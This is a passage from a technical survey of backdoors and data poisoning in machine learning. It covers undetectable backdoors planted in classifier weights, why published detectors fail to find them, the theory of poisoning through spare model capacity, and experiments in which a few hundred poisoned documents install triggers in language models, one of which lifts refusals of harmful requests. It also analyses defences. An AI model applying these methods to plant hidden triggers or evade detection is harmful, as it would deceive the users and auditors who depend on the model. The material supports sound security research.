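where $d$ is the number of layers and $\varepsilon$ can be any positive constant. The activation function multiplies negative values by $\alpha$, and $\gamma$ limits how unevenly each later weight matrix stretches different directions.

The strength depends mainly on how much the first layer compresses the input. Suppose it reduces a million numbers to 1,000, the network has 32 layers, $\gamma=1$ and $\alpha=0.01$, a common default. Each layer reduces the strength by a factor of 100, but $2^{n/m}$ is about $10^{301}$, so the strength remains above $10^{200}$, ignoring constant factors. With 784 inputs and 256 rows, $2^{n/m}$ is only about 8, which is less than the factor of 448 from $\sqrt{nm}$ alone, so the theorem guarantees no advantage.

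The proof-of-concept network has a first layer of this smaller size. Bogdanov and colleagues trained it on Fashion-MNIST, which contains 70,000 small greyscale images of clothing. A linear classifier on its embeddings was about 89% accurate, compared with at most 84% for purely linear models. Rescaling the images to leave room for the trigger lowered the accuracy to about 86.5%. With some settings, an image of an ankle boot was orders of magnitude closer in the embedding to its triggered version than to an image of another ankle boot.

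A second experiment compared the key with what users could find without it. For planted matrices with 100 columns and 10, 20 or 30 rows, the key gave outputs of length between $1.6\times10^{-10}$ and $3.3\times10^{-10}$. The best of three search algorithms reached 0.03, 0.09 and 0.13, hundreds of millions of times longer. A fourth algorithm, the lattice method LLL, can find the planted vector if that vector is too close to an exact solution. In tests with up to 50 columns, this limited how strong the backdoor could be.

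These planted near-solutions are much better than any that chance would produce. With 10 rows and 100 columns, the best signs in an honest matrix should reduce the totals to about a thousandth of their typical size, while the planted signs reduce them to less than a billionth. A tester with unlimited time could therefore tell that the matrix was planted. Bogdanov and colleagues acknowledge that their statistical guarantee does not cover such cases, though they think it plausible that efficient testers would still see no difference. If the planted solution were only as good as chance allows, the key holder's lead over the best search algorithm would, by a rough estimate, be tenfold with 10 rows and disappear with 20 or 30. At these sizes, therefore, no backdoor combines the strength shown in the experiments with the statistical hiding proved in the theorem.

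### Adding noise to a pretrained classifier

All the constructions so far need a step where the honest trainer draws random numbers from a known distribution. A pretrained network has no such step because its weights are already fixed. Choudhary, Patlan and colleagues (2026), in *Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters*, get around this by adding their own random noise.

The attack starts with an honestly trained image classifier and changes only the fully connected layers at the end, which turn the features extracted from an image into class scores. The trigger is a faint pattern that changes each pixel by at most 24 of 255 brightness levels and pushes the features along a secret sparse direction. Small changes to some of the weights amplify this push until the target class gets the highest score. The pattern is the same for every image, so this backdoor is as easy to copy as the one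 for random Fourier features.

To hide the changes, the attacker also adds independent normal noise to the same weights. Choudhary and colleagues compare two versions of the classifier, one with only the noise and one with both the noise and the backdoor. Subtracting the original weights leaves plain noise in the first case and noise with extra variance along a sparse direction in the second. Telling these apart is the sparse PCA problem, so the backdoor is undetectable if that problem is hard. By the theorem, any efficient tester's advantage tends to zero as the layers get wider. This guarantee is weaker than the usual cryptographic standard and does not specify how wide the layers have to be.

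The noisy version can stand in for an honest model only if it has no backdoor itself. To ensure this, Choudhary and colleagues assume that the original classifier's margin, the gap between its highest class score and the next, is at least $\gamma$ on almost all ordinary inputs, and that the noise moves the scores by less than $\gamma/2$. For example, if a picture scores 9 for "cat" and 6 for "dog", moving each score by less than 1.5 cannot change the answer. The noisy version then behaves like the original. In their tests, the two gave the same answer on 97.17% to 99.97% of images.

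*Backdoor Channels Hidden in Latent Space*, the other paper on pretrained models, criticises this comparison because training does not naturally produce classifiers with added noise. Choudhary and colleagues would reply that a sound detector must pass any model that behaves cleanly. If it flags the backdoored version, it must wrongly flag the noisy one about as often. This rules out a detector that is right about every possible model, but the bank does not need one. If honest suppliers do not add noise to their weights, the bank loses little by rejecting every model that shows signs of added noise. As with obfuscation, the theorem protects Snoogle only if honest suppliers take an extra step they have little reason to take.

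Choudhary and colleagues tested three kinds of network on three image datasets: CIFAR-10, SVHN (house numbers) and GTSRB (traffic signs). One was a vision transformer, which processes an image as a sequence of patches. The figures are averages over ten runs.

| Images | Network | Accuracy before | Accuracy with backdoor | Attack success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Small convolutional network | 80.2% | 74.1% | 99.5% |
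| CIFAR-10 | ResNet-18 | 86.8% | 78.3% | 93.5% |
| CIFAR-10 | Vision transformer | 97.5% | 97.3% | 99.6% |
| SVHN | Small convolutional network | 91.1% | 85.2% | 75.5% |
| SVHN | ResNet-18 | 94.3% | 85.2% | 80.4% |
| SVHN | Vision transformer | 96.9% | 95.5% | 95.5% |
| GTSRB | Small convolutional network | 88.7% | 80.8% | 75.0% |
| GTSRB | ResNet-18 | 94.4% | 87.4% | 60.8% |
| GTSRB | Vision transformer | 98.0% | 97.6% | 70.8% |

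The loss of accuracy is a problem for the claim of undetectability. Noise alone lowered accuracy by at most 0.2 percentage points, but the backdoor lowered ResNet-18's accuracy on SVHN by about nine points. Measuring accuracy is an efficient test, so anyone who knows what accuracy to expect could usually tell the backdoored network from the one with only noise. This doesn't contradict the theorem, which only covers what happens as the layers grow. The vision transformers lost at most 1.4 points, which is much closer to the theorem's guarantee.

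The published detectors Neural Cleanse, FeatureRE and UNICORN did poorly. Each tries to reconstruct a trigger by searching for a change to the image or its features that sends inputs to one class. Choudhary and colleagues ran each detector on ten backdoored models and ten noisy models without backdoors per setting, and measured the gap between the two detection rates. The average gap, ignoring sign, was 0.14 for Neural Cleanse, 0.01 for FeatureRE and 0.21 for UNICORN, or 0.12 overall. With so few models, a detector that flagged each one with probability one half would average about 0.18. FeatureRE mostly flagged either every model or none. UNICORN did best on ResNet-18 with SVHN, where it flagged nine of the ten backdoored models but also four of the ten without backdoors.

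Further training on a few hundred clean images weakened the backdoor in some cases but not others. After 20 passes through the images, the attack still succeeded more than 99% of the time on CIFAR-10 with the convolutional network and the transformer. For ResNet-18 on SVHN, its success rate fell from 80.4% to 3.1%. Accuracy on clean images often recovered after a single pass, even where the backdoor survived, so a user could conclude too soon that the model was safe.

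### Using directions the network has already learned

*Backdoor Channels Hidden in Latent Space* avoids the artificial noise but offers a conjecture rather than a theorem like that of Choudhary and colleagues. Its premise is that a network that distinguishes two classes must already have an internal direction that separates them. The attacker finds this direction, keeps only its largest entries and strengthens it in a layer just before the output. The attacker then merges that layer into the output layer, so the finished network has its usual architecture. An optimised pattern added to the image pushes it from a chosen source class, such as "ship", towards a target class, such as "truck".

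Because the distribution of trained weights is unknown, the paper assumes that they vary about equally in most directions, apart from a few strong ones that reflect the data, so that one more strong direction does not stand out. Detecting the backdoor means deciding which of two unknown distributions the weights came from. The paper conjectures that for some settings no practical test can do this reliably, even if the tester knows which direction the attacker strengthened and by how much. It does not specify these settings, and it assumes that the tester cannot train clean models for comparison.

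The experiments covered ResNet-18 and a vision transformer on CIFAR-10 and three medical image datasets, with 16 combinations of network, data and classes. The attack succeeded on 85% to 100% of triggered images. Accuracy on clean images fell by up to nine percentage points for ResNet-18 and up to three for the transformer.

These success rates overstate what the backdoor contributes, because the triggers often worked on clean networks too. In nine of the 16 combinations, the trigger changed the clean network's answer to the target class more than half the time. For one pair of tissue types, the backdoor raised the success rate only from 96% to 100%, so an attacker would gain little over using an ordinary adversarial example. In the most favourable case, with images of blood cells, the backdoor raised the rate from 0% to 89%.

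Neural Cleanse did not detect the backdoor in any of the 16 combinations. But it works best on small, localised triggers and can miss patterns spread over the whole image, so this is weak evidence that the weights are hard to distinguish from those of an honestly trained network. Deleting weights, limiting their size or adding noise to them left attack success between 35% and 100% when the defender accepted a loss of at most 5% in clean accuracy.

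### The unknown distribution of honest models

The training algorithm exactly specifies the distribution of an honest random first layer. The weights of a fully trained network, however, depend on the starting values, the data, the order of the examples and perhaps millions of small updates. Anyone with enough computing power can sample from the distribution of these weights by training again, but nobody has a formula for it. *Backdoor Channels Hidden in Latent Space* concludes that proving a backdoor undetectable in a trained network would probably require such a formula.

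The definition of undetectability only compares two distributions, so it also applies to deep and pretrained networks, but proving that a backdoor meets it is harder for them. In the 2022 reduction, vectors from a hard problem could serve directly as weights because honest weights were also drawn from a normal distribution. Nobody knows how to turn such a problem into weights that look exactly like honestly trained ones. The signature backdoor avoids this difficulty because it leaves the honest model intact and the tester sees only the outputs.

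Defenders face the same gap in knowledge. The Marchenko–Pastur law predicts how much the variance should differ between directions in a purely random matrix, but honest training also creates directions far outside the predicted range. A defender who finds one therefore cannot tell from the law whether it is a learned feature or a backdoor. Training many clean networks in the same way would show what is normal, but a customer with the resources to do that would have little need for Snoogle.

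An attacker can avoid having to imitate the unknown distribution of trained networks by planting the backdoor before training starts. If the altered starting weights are indistinguishable from honest ones and the rest of the training is honest, the finished network is also indistinguishable from an honest one, whatever its distribution. But the backdoor then has to survive the training of every layer, and Goldwasser and colleagues left open whether it can. Bogdanov and colleagues avoid this question by freezing the first layer. A backdoor planted after training doesn't have to survive it, but the attacker then has no known distribution to imitate.

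## How spare capacity lets poisoned data install a trigger

Unlike Snoogle, a poisoner has to install its trigger through an honest learner that fits the data it is given. Manoj and Blum show that this can work when the hypothesis class has spare capacity to fit the poisoned examples without making mistakes on real ones. They argue that the attack must fail without that capacity.

### The attacker's goal

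The model has two labels, 1 and −1, and a true labelling $h^*$ that belongs to the learner's hypothesis class $\mathcal H$, so at least one classifier in the class makes no errors. The learner uses ERM. The attacker knows the true labelling and the data distribution but does not need to see the learner's training set.

The attacker chooses a target label $t$ ("not spam" for the spam filter), a patch function and a number $m$ of examples to poison. The attacker then draws $m$ random examples whose true label is the opposite of $t$, applies the patch to each, labels them $t$ and adds them to the training set. Because a patch never changes the true label, every poisoned example is mislabeled.

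The attack has to meet two conditions:

- Some classifier in $\mathcal H$ makes no errors on the clean and poisoned examples together.
- However many clean examples the learner has, with probability at least $1-\delta$ the classifier $\hat h$ that ERM returns satisfies

$$\Pr\big[\hat h(\mathrm{patch}(x))=t \,\big|\, h^*(x)\neq t\big]\ge 1-\varepsilon.$$

The trigger must work on all but a fraction $\varepsilon$ of the inputs the attacker targets, and the training errors must not reveal the attack. If the learner has enough clean examples, $\hat h$ is also accurate on ordinary inputs, by the usual PAC guarantee.

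### A trigger in an unused direction

Suppose each input has three coordinates, but $x_3=0$ in all real data. The first coordinate, $x_1$, lies between −5 and 5, and its sign is the true label. The learner uses linear classifiers, which output the sign of $w_1x_1+w_2x_2+w_3x_3$. Because $x_3$ is always zero, the clean data do not constrain $w_3$.

The attacker's patch adds 1 to $x_3$, which doesn't affect the true label because that depends only on $x_1$. The attacker patches some negative examples and labels them positive. A classifier with weights $(1,0,6)$ then fits all the training examples, including the poisoned ones. It gives the clean input $(-3,2,0)$ a score of $-3$ and the patched input $(-3,2,1)$ a score of $-3+6=3$, so the patch flips the prediction from negative to positive. With any value of $w_3$ above 5, the patch would flip the prediction for every negative input.

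ERM may choose a smaller weight, because it only has to fit the poisoned examples in the training set. Suppose it has found the right weights for $x_1$ and $x_2$. If the lowest $x_1$ among the poisoned examples is −4.2, then $w_3=4.3$ is enough to fit them all, but the trigger fails on an input with $x_1=-4.8$. With $m$ poisoned examples, a new input has a lower $x_1$ than all of them with probability at most $1/(m+1)$. So 99 poisoned examples are enough to bring the average failure rate down to 1%, however many clean examples the learner has.

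Manoj and Blum extend this to any classifier that adds up weighted features of the input. Suppose some features are unused, meaning they are always zero in real data. A patch can serve as a trigger if it makes an unused feature nonzero, always with the same sign, and leaves the other features unchanged. For example, a spam filter that counts words has a feature for each word in its vocabulary, so the attacker can use any of those words that never appears in real mail. They again prove this by putting a large enough weight on the unused feature.

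For linear classifiers, the unused feature can be any direction at right angles to the data. If the data lie in an $s$-dimensional subspace of a $d$-dimensional space, there are $d-s$ independent directions of this kind.

An attacker who doesn't know which directions the data occupy can pick one at random, provided there are enough dimensions. If the data lie in an $s$-dimensional subspace of a $d$-dimensional space, a random vector of length 1 typically has a component of length about $\sqrt{s/d}$ inside that subspace. With $s=100$ and $d=1{,}000{,}000$, this is about 0.01, so nearly all of the vector lies in unused directions. The small component inside the subspace doesn't interfere with the attack if it is shorter than the true classifier's margin $\gamma$, because every real input lies at least $\gamma$ from the boundary between the classes and so keeps its true label.

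Manoj and Blum prove that a random direction works with probability at least $1-\delta$ once $d$ is on the order of $s\log(s/\delta)/\gamma^2$. Manoj (2025), in *A Geometric Approach to Problems in Optimization and Data Science*, lowers the required dimension to the order of $(s+\log(1/\delta))/\gamma^2$. For $s=100$, $\gamma=0.1$ and $\delta=0.01$, it falls from about 92,000 to about 10,500, ignoring constant factors.

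All these attacks need a large enough weight on the unused direction, so a learner can resist them by limiting its weights. Suppose it must score positive examples at least 1 and negative ones at most −1, using a weight vector no longer than $1/\gamma$, the shortest length that fits the clean data. A patch of length at most $\gamma$ can then change a score by at most 1, but the trigger has to raise a score from −1 or below to 1 or above, a change of at least 2. Manoj and Blum conclude that this learner cannot fit a sufficiently poisoned training set perfectly. However, the defense requires knowing $\gamma$ in advance, and the proof does not cover longer patches.

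### Memorization capacity

In the three-dimensional example, ERM in effect learns two classifiers at once: the true one on the plane where the data lie, and the attacker's one off it. Memorization capacity measures how much room a class has for this. Take $k$ non-empty sets of inputs that do not overlap. The class can memorize these sets on top of $h^*$ if, for each of the $2^k$ ways of assigning one label to each set, it contains a classifier that

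- gives every input in each set the assigned label, and
- agrees with $h^*$ on real data with probability 1.

The memorization capacity is the largest $k$ for which such sets exist. Real inputs fall into these sets with probability zero, because the class must be able to give each set either label while still agreeing with $h^*$ on real data.

The memorization capacity cannot exceed the VC dimension. If we take one point from each of the $k$ sets, the class can label these $k$ points in all $2^k$ ways, so its VC dimension is at least $k$. The capacity may be much smaller than the VC dimension, because it measures only the freedom that remains after the class has fitted the real data, while VC dimension measures all the freedom the class has. For example, a linear classifier in $d$ dimensions has no freedom left if the data completely determine its weights. But if every real input is the zero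 vector, the classifier can still label the $d$ coordinate directions in any way, so all of its VC dimension is spare.

A set matters for a backdoor only if the attacker can reach it. The patch has to carry the real inputs of one class into the set, so Manoj and Blum count only sets of the form

$$X=\{\mathrm{patch}(x): x \text{ is a real input with } h^*(x)\neq t\}$$

for patches that the attacker may use. The capacity therefore depends on the patches as well as on the classifier. In the three-dimensional example, a learner might replace its linear classifier with a polynomial of degree 10 in $x_1$ and $x_2$. This has 66 coefficients instead of three weights, but it ignores $x_3$, so adding 1 to $x_3$ does nothing.

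### Why spare capacity decides the outcome

If the capacity for the attacker's patches is at least 1, the attack works. Some classifier fits the clean and poisoned examples together, so ERM returns one with no training errors. The poisoned examples are also a random sample of their own, drawn from the distribution of patched inputs with the label $t$. The PAC guarantee applies to this sample separately. A classifier with no errors on a number of poisoned examples of the order of

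$$\frac{\mathrm{VC}(\mathcal H)+\log(1/\delta)}{\varepsilon}$$

almost certainly gives the label $t$ to all but a fraction $\varepsilon$ of new patched inputs. Clean data cannot prevent this, because the backdoored classifier fits them perfectly too. If the capacity is at least $k$, the attacker can install $k$ triggers at once, each with its own target label.

Manoj and Blum also prove the converse, that a successful attack requires a capacity of at least 1. Let $X$ be the set of patched inputs. If real inputs fell into $X$ with positive probability, a classifier that mislabelled $X$ would also err on real data, so a classifier that is accurate enough on real data could not mislabel $X$. Therefore $X$ must have probability zero. The true labelling and the attacker's classifier are both right on real data, but the true labelling gives $X$ its correct label while the attacker's classifier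 gives it the label $t$. The class can therefore memorize $X$.

This proof has a gap when inputs can be arbitrarily large. A successful trigger may fail on a small fraction of inputs, but memorizing $X$ means labelling every point in it. Suppose $x_1$ and $x_2$ in the three-dimensional example are normally distributed. No finite weight on $x_3$ exceeds every possible $|x_1|$, so no linear classifier memorizes the patched inputs, and the capacity for patches that add a fixed vector is zero. The attack still succeeds, because every finite training set has a largest $|x_1|$ and ERM can find a weight that exceeds it. The proof has no such gap if there are only finitely many possible inputs, as on any computer, because a classifier with a low enough error rate then makes no errors.

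### Three learning problems

A linear classifier is vulnerable when its data lie in a subspace, using only $s$ of $d$ dimensions. If the data are also within a bounded distance of the origin and have some margin, the memorization capacity is at least $d-s$. The attacker can use a different unused direction for each trigger, and the classifier can put a separate weight on each. For example, if 60 of the 784 pixels are black in every image of a set of handwritten digits, the attacker could install 60 triggers, each of which lights up a different one of these pixels.

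The capacity is zero when the data leave no gaps. Manoj and Blum prove this for linear classifiers through the origin when the inputs fill a convex body, such as a ball or a cube, and every small region of the body has positive probability. For example, if the inputs are spread evenly over a disc, two classifiers whose boundaries cross at the centre at an angle of 1° disagree on two thin wedges that make up about 0.56% of the disc. An attacker therefore cannot change the true classifier to install a trigger without causing errors on real data.

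This protection disappears if the data have a gap between the classes. Let the true label again be the sign of $x_1$, but let inputs have only two coordinates, with $x_1$ between 1 and 5 or between −5 and −1, and $x_2$ between −1 and 1. The data vary in both dimensions, yet a classifier with weights $(1,0.9)$ labels all of them correctly. If the attacker adds 10 to $x_2$, this classifier gives every patched negative input a score of at least $-5+0.9\cdot9=3.1$ and labels it positive. Checking that $x_2$ is in its normal range would stop this trigger, but a learner that only minimises training errors does not check this.

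Some classes have spare capacity even when real inputs can occur anywhere. Suppose inputs are spread evenly between 0 and 1, the learner's classifiers can change their answer up to $d$ times over that interval, and the true labelling changes only $s$ times. Giving a single point a different label takes two changes, one to switch the answer and one to switch it back, so the capacity is at least $\lfloor(d-s)/2\rfloor$. With $d=10$ and $s=4$, the class can memorize three isolated points, each of which has probability zero.

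An attacker could make little use of such points. The patch would have to map every input of one class to the same point, erasing everything else about the input. A spammer, for example, would have to replace every advertisement with the same fixed message. A patch that shifts all inputs by the same amount keeps them distinct, but it turns an interval into another interval, which has positive probability, so the capacity for such patches is zero.

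### Triggers that cost a little accuracy

A capacity of zero rules out a trigger that doesn't reduce accuracy. An attacker may accept a trigger that reduces accuracy slightly, but Manoj and Blum's definition of success excludes this case because it requires a classifier with no training errors.

Suppose one loan application in a thousand asks for an amount ending in 13, and half of these deserve refusal. A classifier that approves them all errs on only 0.05% of real applications, which the bank is unlikely to notice. The set of such applications has positive probability, so it does not count towards memorization capacity. The attacker can still take applications that deserve refusal, change their amounts to end in 13, and add them to the training data labeled as approved.

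Here, however, some clean examples contradict the poisoned ones. Among 100,000 clean applications, about 50 have an amount ending in 13 and the label "refuse". If ERM can return only the true labelling or the backdoored one, it returns the backdoored one once there are more than about 50 poisoned examples. With ten million clean applications, the attacker needs more than about 5,000, so the required number now grows with the amount of clean data.

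Real data often have a similar effect even without a planted trigger. If some labels are wrong, or if no classifier in the class matches the true labelling, ERM already makes some errors, and a poisoner can influence which ones. Manoj and Blum's equivalence does not cover these cases, nor patches that sometimes change the true label. A bank with a capacity of zero can therefore rule out perfect triggers but still needs to estimate how much an imperfect one would reduce accuracy.

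### How many poisoned examples the bound requires

A linear classifier through the origin in 1,000 dimensions has VC dimension 1,000. For a trigger that works on 95% of inputs with probability 99%, Manoj and Blum's formula gives

$$\frac{1000+\log 100}{0.05}\approx 20{,}000$$

poisoned examples, up to a constant factor. This is about 2% of a training set of a million examples, but only 0.002% of a billion. The standard bound for ERM also multiplies the VC dimension by $\log(1/\varepsilon)$, which Manoj and Blum leave out. Including it raises the figure to about 60,000.

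The attacker will often need far fewer poisoned examples than the formula gives. The formula allows for a learner with no clean data, so that the poisoned examples have to determine the whole classifier. Suppose plentiful clean data have already fixed the weights in the directions that the data use. The patch adds the same vector to every input, so it shifts every score by the same amount, and only this amount remains to be learned. The trigger fails on more than 5% of inputs only if no poisoned example came from the 5% that need the largest shift. As with the income cut-offs, 90 examples are enough to bring the chance of this below 1%, whatever the number of dimensions. Clean data help the attacker in this case because they leave less for the poisoned examples to determine.

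### Experiments with language models

Souly, Rando and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute tested whether the number of poisoned examples matters more than their share of the data in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025). They trained language models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters from scratch on about 20 tokens (words or pieces of words) per parameter, so the largest trained on 260 billion tokens. For the two smallest sizes, they also tried half and double the number of tokens per parameter. They added 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents to the data and trained three models for each combination, 72 in total.

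Each poisoned document contained up to 1,000 characters of ordinary text, then a short trigger string, then 400 to 900 random tokens. The attack was meant to make the model write gibberish after the trigger and normal text otherwise. Souly and colleagues measured this by perplexity, which is higher for less predictable text. They counted the attack as a success if perplexity rose by more than 50 after the trigger.

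The attack worked at every model size with 250 poisoned documents, raising perplexity by more than 200, but failed with 100. The 250 documents contained about 420,000 tokens, or 0.0035% of the training data for the 600-million-parameter model and 0.00016% for the 13-billion-parameter one. Earlier work had assumed that the attacker controls a fixed share of the data, such as 0.1%. For the largest model, that share would have meant about 155,000 documents of the same length.

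A second set of experiments used a trigger that makes the model switch from English to German. Souly and colleagues resumed training Pythia, an open model with 6.9 billion parameters, from halfway through its original run, and varied the share of poisoned examples from 0.1% to 5%. Models that had seen the same number of poisoned examples switched language about equally often, whatever the share. The main exception was that each poisoned example had less effect when many were packed into the same training step. Souly and colleagues suggest that the model needs a certain number of separate updates to learn the trigger.

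The pattern also held in fine-tuning, the further training that adapts a finished model to a task. Souly and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to refuse harmful requests unless the trigger was present. Increasing the data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples barely changed the number of poisoned examples needed. A formula they fitted to the results puts the number needed for an 80% success rate at about 30 with 1,000 examples and 34 with 100,000, though they caution that other formulas would fit the data equally well. For GPT-3.5-turbo and the German trigger, 50 to 90 poisoned examples gave a success rate above 80% whether the dataset had 1,000, 10,000 or 100,000 examples.

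### Where the theory and the experiments differ

The experiments support Manoj and Blum's prediction that an attacker needs a certain number of poisoned examples rather than a certain share of the data. Their explanation is plausible for language models too, since ordinary documents almost never contain the trigger string, so training on them does not teach the model to ignore it. Models of this size probably also have ample spare capacity to memorise one more rule.

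However, the formula for the number of examples is useless here, because a neural network's VC dimension is typically at least as large as its number of weights. For the 13-billion-parameter model and $\varepsilon=0.05$, the formula would require at least 260 billion poisoned examples, one for every token in the training data. It would also require about 22 times as many poisoned examples for the largest model as for the smallest, whereas the experiments found no increase. Manoj and Blum point out that arguments from VC dimension do not explain why neural networks do well on new data. The estimate of 90 examples is much closer to the experimental result, but it applies to a linear classifier with a fixed patch, so the similarity may be a coincidence.

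Neural networks also do not learn by ERM. The training examples alone determine which classifiers ERM may return, but the experiments showed that the training procedure also matters. For GPT-3.5-turbo, multiplying the learning rate, which sets the size of each update, by 16 reduced the number of poisoned examples needed for 80% success from 90 to 20.

Training on clean data also weakened triggers. When Souly and colleagues put all the poisoned examples at the start of Llama's fine-tuning, the clean examples that followed eventually brought the attack's success rate down to nearly zero. In Pythia, the language switch faded during further clean training, though slowly. In Manoj and Blum's model, clean examples cannot remove a trigger, because a backdoored classifier already fits them perfectly, but a trained network can apparently forget a rule that nothing in the new data contradicts. Souly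 and colleagues did not show that a trigger from pretraining would survive the full safety training of a commercial model.

### Damage that depends on the share of poisoned data

The share of corrupted data does matter if the attacker wants to make a model less accurate overall. *Fundamentals for Binary Classification Under Label Noise* (2026) gives an example in which corrupting slightly more than a fraction $\varepsilon/2$ of the training data can force ERM to return a classifier with an error of at least $\varepsilon$. As in the example of loan amounts ending in 13, the corrupted examples have to outnumber the clean ones in a particular region. Here the region contains a fraction $\varepsilon$ of the data, so the attacker has to corrupt slightly more than half of the examples in it. To force an error of 1%, the attacker would have to corrupt about 5,000 examples out of a million, or five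 million out of a billion.

Halder, Dey and Pehlevan study the gradual version of this damage in language models in *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning* (2026). They trained pairs of models that differed only in whether a fraction $\epsilon$ of the training tokens was corrupt, and compared their perplexity on clean text. The relative increase in perplexity was roughly $C\epsilon^a$, where the exponent $a$ was not a whole number and varied with model size and training time.

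A smooth model of learning would predict an exponent of $a=2$. A small fraction $\epsilon$ of poisoned data moves the learned parameters by an amount proportional to $\epsilon$. Near the best parameters for clean data, the loss grows with the square of the distance from them, so the damage is proportional to $\epsilon^2$. Halder and colleagues prove that other exponents require some departure from smoothness, and they propose that rare but informative examples cause it. A learner can reduce the influence of poisoned examples by limiting the influence of all extreme examples, but it then loses some of the information in the rare ones.

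They solve a simplified regression model in which $q$ describes how rare extreme examples are and $\epsilon$ is the share of poisoned data. The damage scales as $\epsilon^{q/(q+2)}$ if the number of dimensions grows in proportion to the number of examples, and as $\epsilon^{2-2/q}$ if there are far more examples than dimensions. For $q=4$, doubling the share of poisoned data multiplies the damage by about 1.6 in the first case and 2.8 in the second. They hypothesize a link between this model and real language models but do not measure whether a trigger works. Their results are therefore compatible with a backdoor that needs only 250 documents, since a few hundred documents in billions can install a new rule while leaving the model's general quality almost unchanged.

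### Poisoned examples with correct labels

Anyone who reads the emails poisoned by Manoj and Blum's attacker can see that they are spam with the wrong label. A clean-label attack avoids mislabelling by adding the trigger only to examples that already have the target label. For instance, the attacker might add a faint pattern to some photographs of cats, correctly labelled "cat", in the hope that the model will later classify a dog with the same pattern as a cat.

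Yu, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Generalization Bound and New Algorithm for Clean-Label Backdoor Attack*, prove two bounds for neural networks trained on such data. Let $\alpha$ be the fraction of the target class that carries the trigger. The error on new clean inputs is, with high probability, at most

$$\frac{4-2\alpha}{1-\alpha}$$

times the training error, plus a term that shrinks as the training set grows. With $\alpha=0.1$ and a training error of 1%, this gives about 4.2%. The proof sets the poisoned examples aside and applies an ordinary guarantee to the rest, which are still a fair sample of real data. The attacker can therefore count on the model to remain accurate without the trigger.

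It is harder to guarantee that the trigger works, because the network never sees a dog with the pattern during training. It might learn to recognise the cats by their ears and ignore the pattern. Yu and colleagues show that the trigger carries over to dogs under three conditions:

- A network trained on clean data no longer recognises the cats once they carry the pattern. The usual features of a cat then do not help to fit the poisoned examples, which pushes the new network towards using the pattern.
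- The patterns for dogs resemble those for cats. The attacker may adapt the pattern to each image, so this is not automatic.
- The pattern acts as a shortcut. Compared with the clean network, the poisoned one raises its score for "cat" by about the same amount for the pattern alone as for an image with the pattern.

The attacker cannot check the last condition in advance, because it concerns a network the victim has not yet trained. Yu and colleagues use the conditions as a guide for designing a practical attack, which combines a pattern that fools a clean network with one that is easy to learn as a shortcut.

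Their bound on the trigger's failure rate does not show that a constant number of poisoned examples is enough. The bound includes the average training loss and a measure of the network's complexity, both divided by $\alpha$. The complexity term typically shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt N$ for $N$ training examples, so the bound is useful only if $\alpha$ is well above $1/\sqrt N$. If the target class is a fixed share of the data, the number of poisoned examples must then grow faster than $\sqrt N$, so a hundredfold increase in data would require more than ten times as many. This growth may only reflect the method of proof. Manoj and Blum avoid it by treating the poisoned examples as a separate sample, but their argument relies on wrong labels, which show the learner directly what the trigger should do.

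## When poisoned training data can be detected, filtered or outvoted

In Manoj and Blum's model, an attacker can implant a trigger because ERM accepts any classifier that fits the training set. A learning algorithm that requires more than a good fit can sometimes keep the trigger out, or at least detect a problem with the data. Manoj and Blum analyse several such defences, all of which require some knowledge of what the trigger might look like. Another defence trains many models on separate parts of the data and combines their predictions by vote. It requires no knowledge of the trigger, but its guarantee covers only a limited number of poisoned examples.

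### A limit on the weights

The simplest defence is the weight limit from the previous section, which keeps a linear classifier's weight vector no longer than $1/\gamma$. Suppose that in the three-dimensional example $x_1$ is always at least 1 away from zero. Then the margin $\gamma$ is 1, so the weight vector can have length at most 1. The true classifier, with weights $(1,0,0)$, has length exactly 1. ERM installed the trigger with a weight of 6 on $x_3$, which the limit rules out. Even a weight of 0.5 on $x_3$ would leave at most 0.87 for $x_1$, so the clean input $(1,0,0)$ would score below the required 1.

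Manoj and Blum prove that this learner cannot perfectly fit a sufficiently poisoned training set. They only need to show that a perfect fit would classify at least one negative input correctly without the patch and incorrectly with it, so loose error bounds are enough. For inputs of length at most 1 and $\gamma=0.1$, about 1,200 examples of each kind are enough for 99% confidence in any number of dimensions, ignoring constant factors.

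The leftover training errors are a warning sign, because the model would have fitted clean data perfectly. They do not show which examples are poisoned, however, and a few accidental labelling mistakes could also cause such errors.

### Training against the worst patch

For other kinds of classifier, Manoj and Blum use the robust loss, which is the fraction of examples that the classifier gets wrong under the worst permitted patch:

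$$L(h,S)=\frac{1}{|S|}\sum_{(x,y)\in S}\;\max_{\text{patch}}\;\mathbb 1\big[h(\mathrm{patch}(x))\neq y\big].$$

The term in the sum is 1 if some patch makes the classifier mislabel that example, and 0 otherwise. Leaving the input unchanged counts as a patch, so the robust loss includes ordinary errors. A classifier with low robust loss must label spam as spam no matter which permitted mark the spammer adds, so it cannot also learn that one of these marks means "not spam".

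The learner looks for the classifier with the lowest robust loss on the training set, keeps it if that loss is at most $2\varepsilon$, and otherwise rejects the data. Manoj and Blum prove that, with enough data, this learner almost certainly either returns a classifier that resists the backdoor or rejects the training set.

Whether the learner keeps a robust classifier or rejects the data depends on the share of poisoned examples. The true labelling has no robust loss on clean examples and gets every poisoned one wrong, so its robust loss equals the poisoned share. Take $\varepsilon=1\%$. If 1% of the examples are poisoned, some classifier has a robust loss of 1% or less, and the learner keeps the best one it finds. That classifier's robust loss on the clean examples is little more than 1%, so the trigger rarely works. If 10% are poisoned, a classifier must fit at least four fifths of the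 poisoned examples to pass with a robust loss of at most 2%. The trigger would then work on most new inputs of the class the attacker targets, which contradicts a low robust loss on the clean data, so no classifier passes and the learner rejects the data.

### A trial on handwritten digits

Manoj and Blum tested the procedure on MNIST, a set of 60,000 training images of handwritten digits. The trigger was a faint "X" in the top left corner, which changed no pixel by more than 0.3 on a scale from 0 to 1. They added the "X" to images of other digits, labelled these images with a target digit, and mixed them into the training set so that these made up between 5% and 30% of it. They trained a small convolutional network in the ordinary way and again with adversarial training, which searches in 40 small steps for the most harmful change to each image within the limit of 0.3 per pixel, then trains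 the network on the changed images.

For the target digit 0, the trigger works if the network classifies another digit with an "X" as a 0.

| Poisoned share | Trigger works, ordinary training | Trigger works, adversarial training | Robust training loss, adversarial training | Test error, adversarial training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0% | 0% | 9% | 2% |
| 5% | 100% | 0% | 13% | 3% |
| 15% | 100% | 1% | 24% | 3% |
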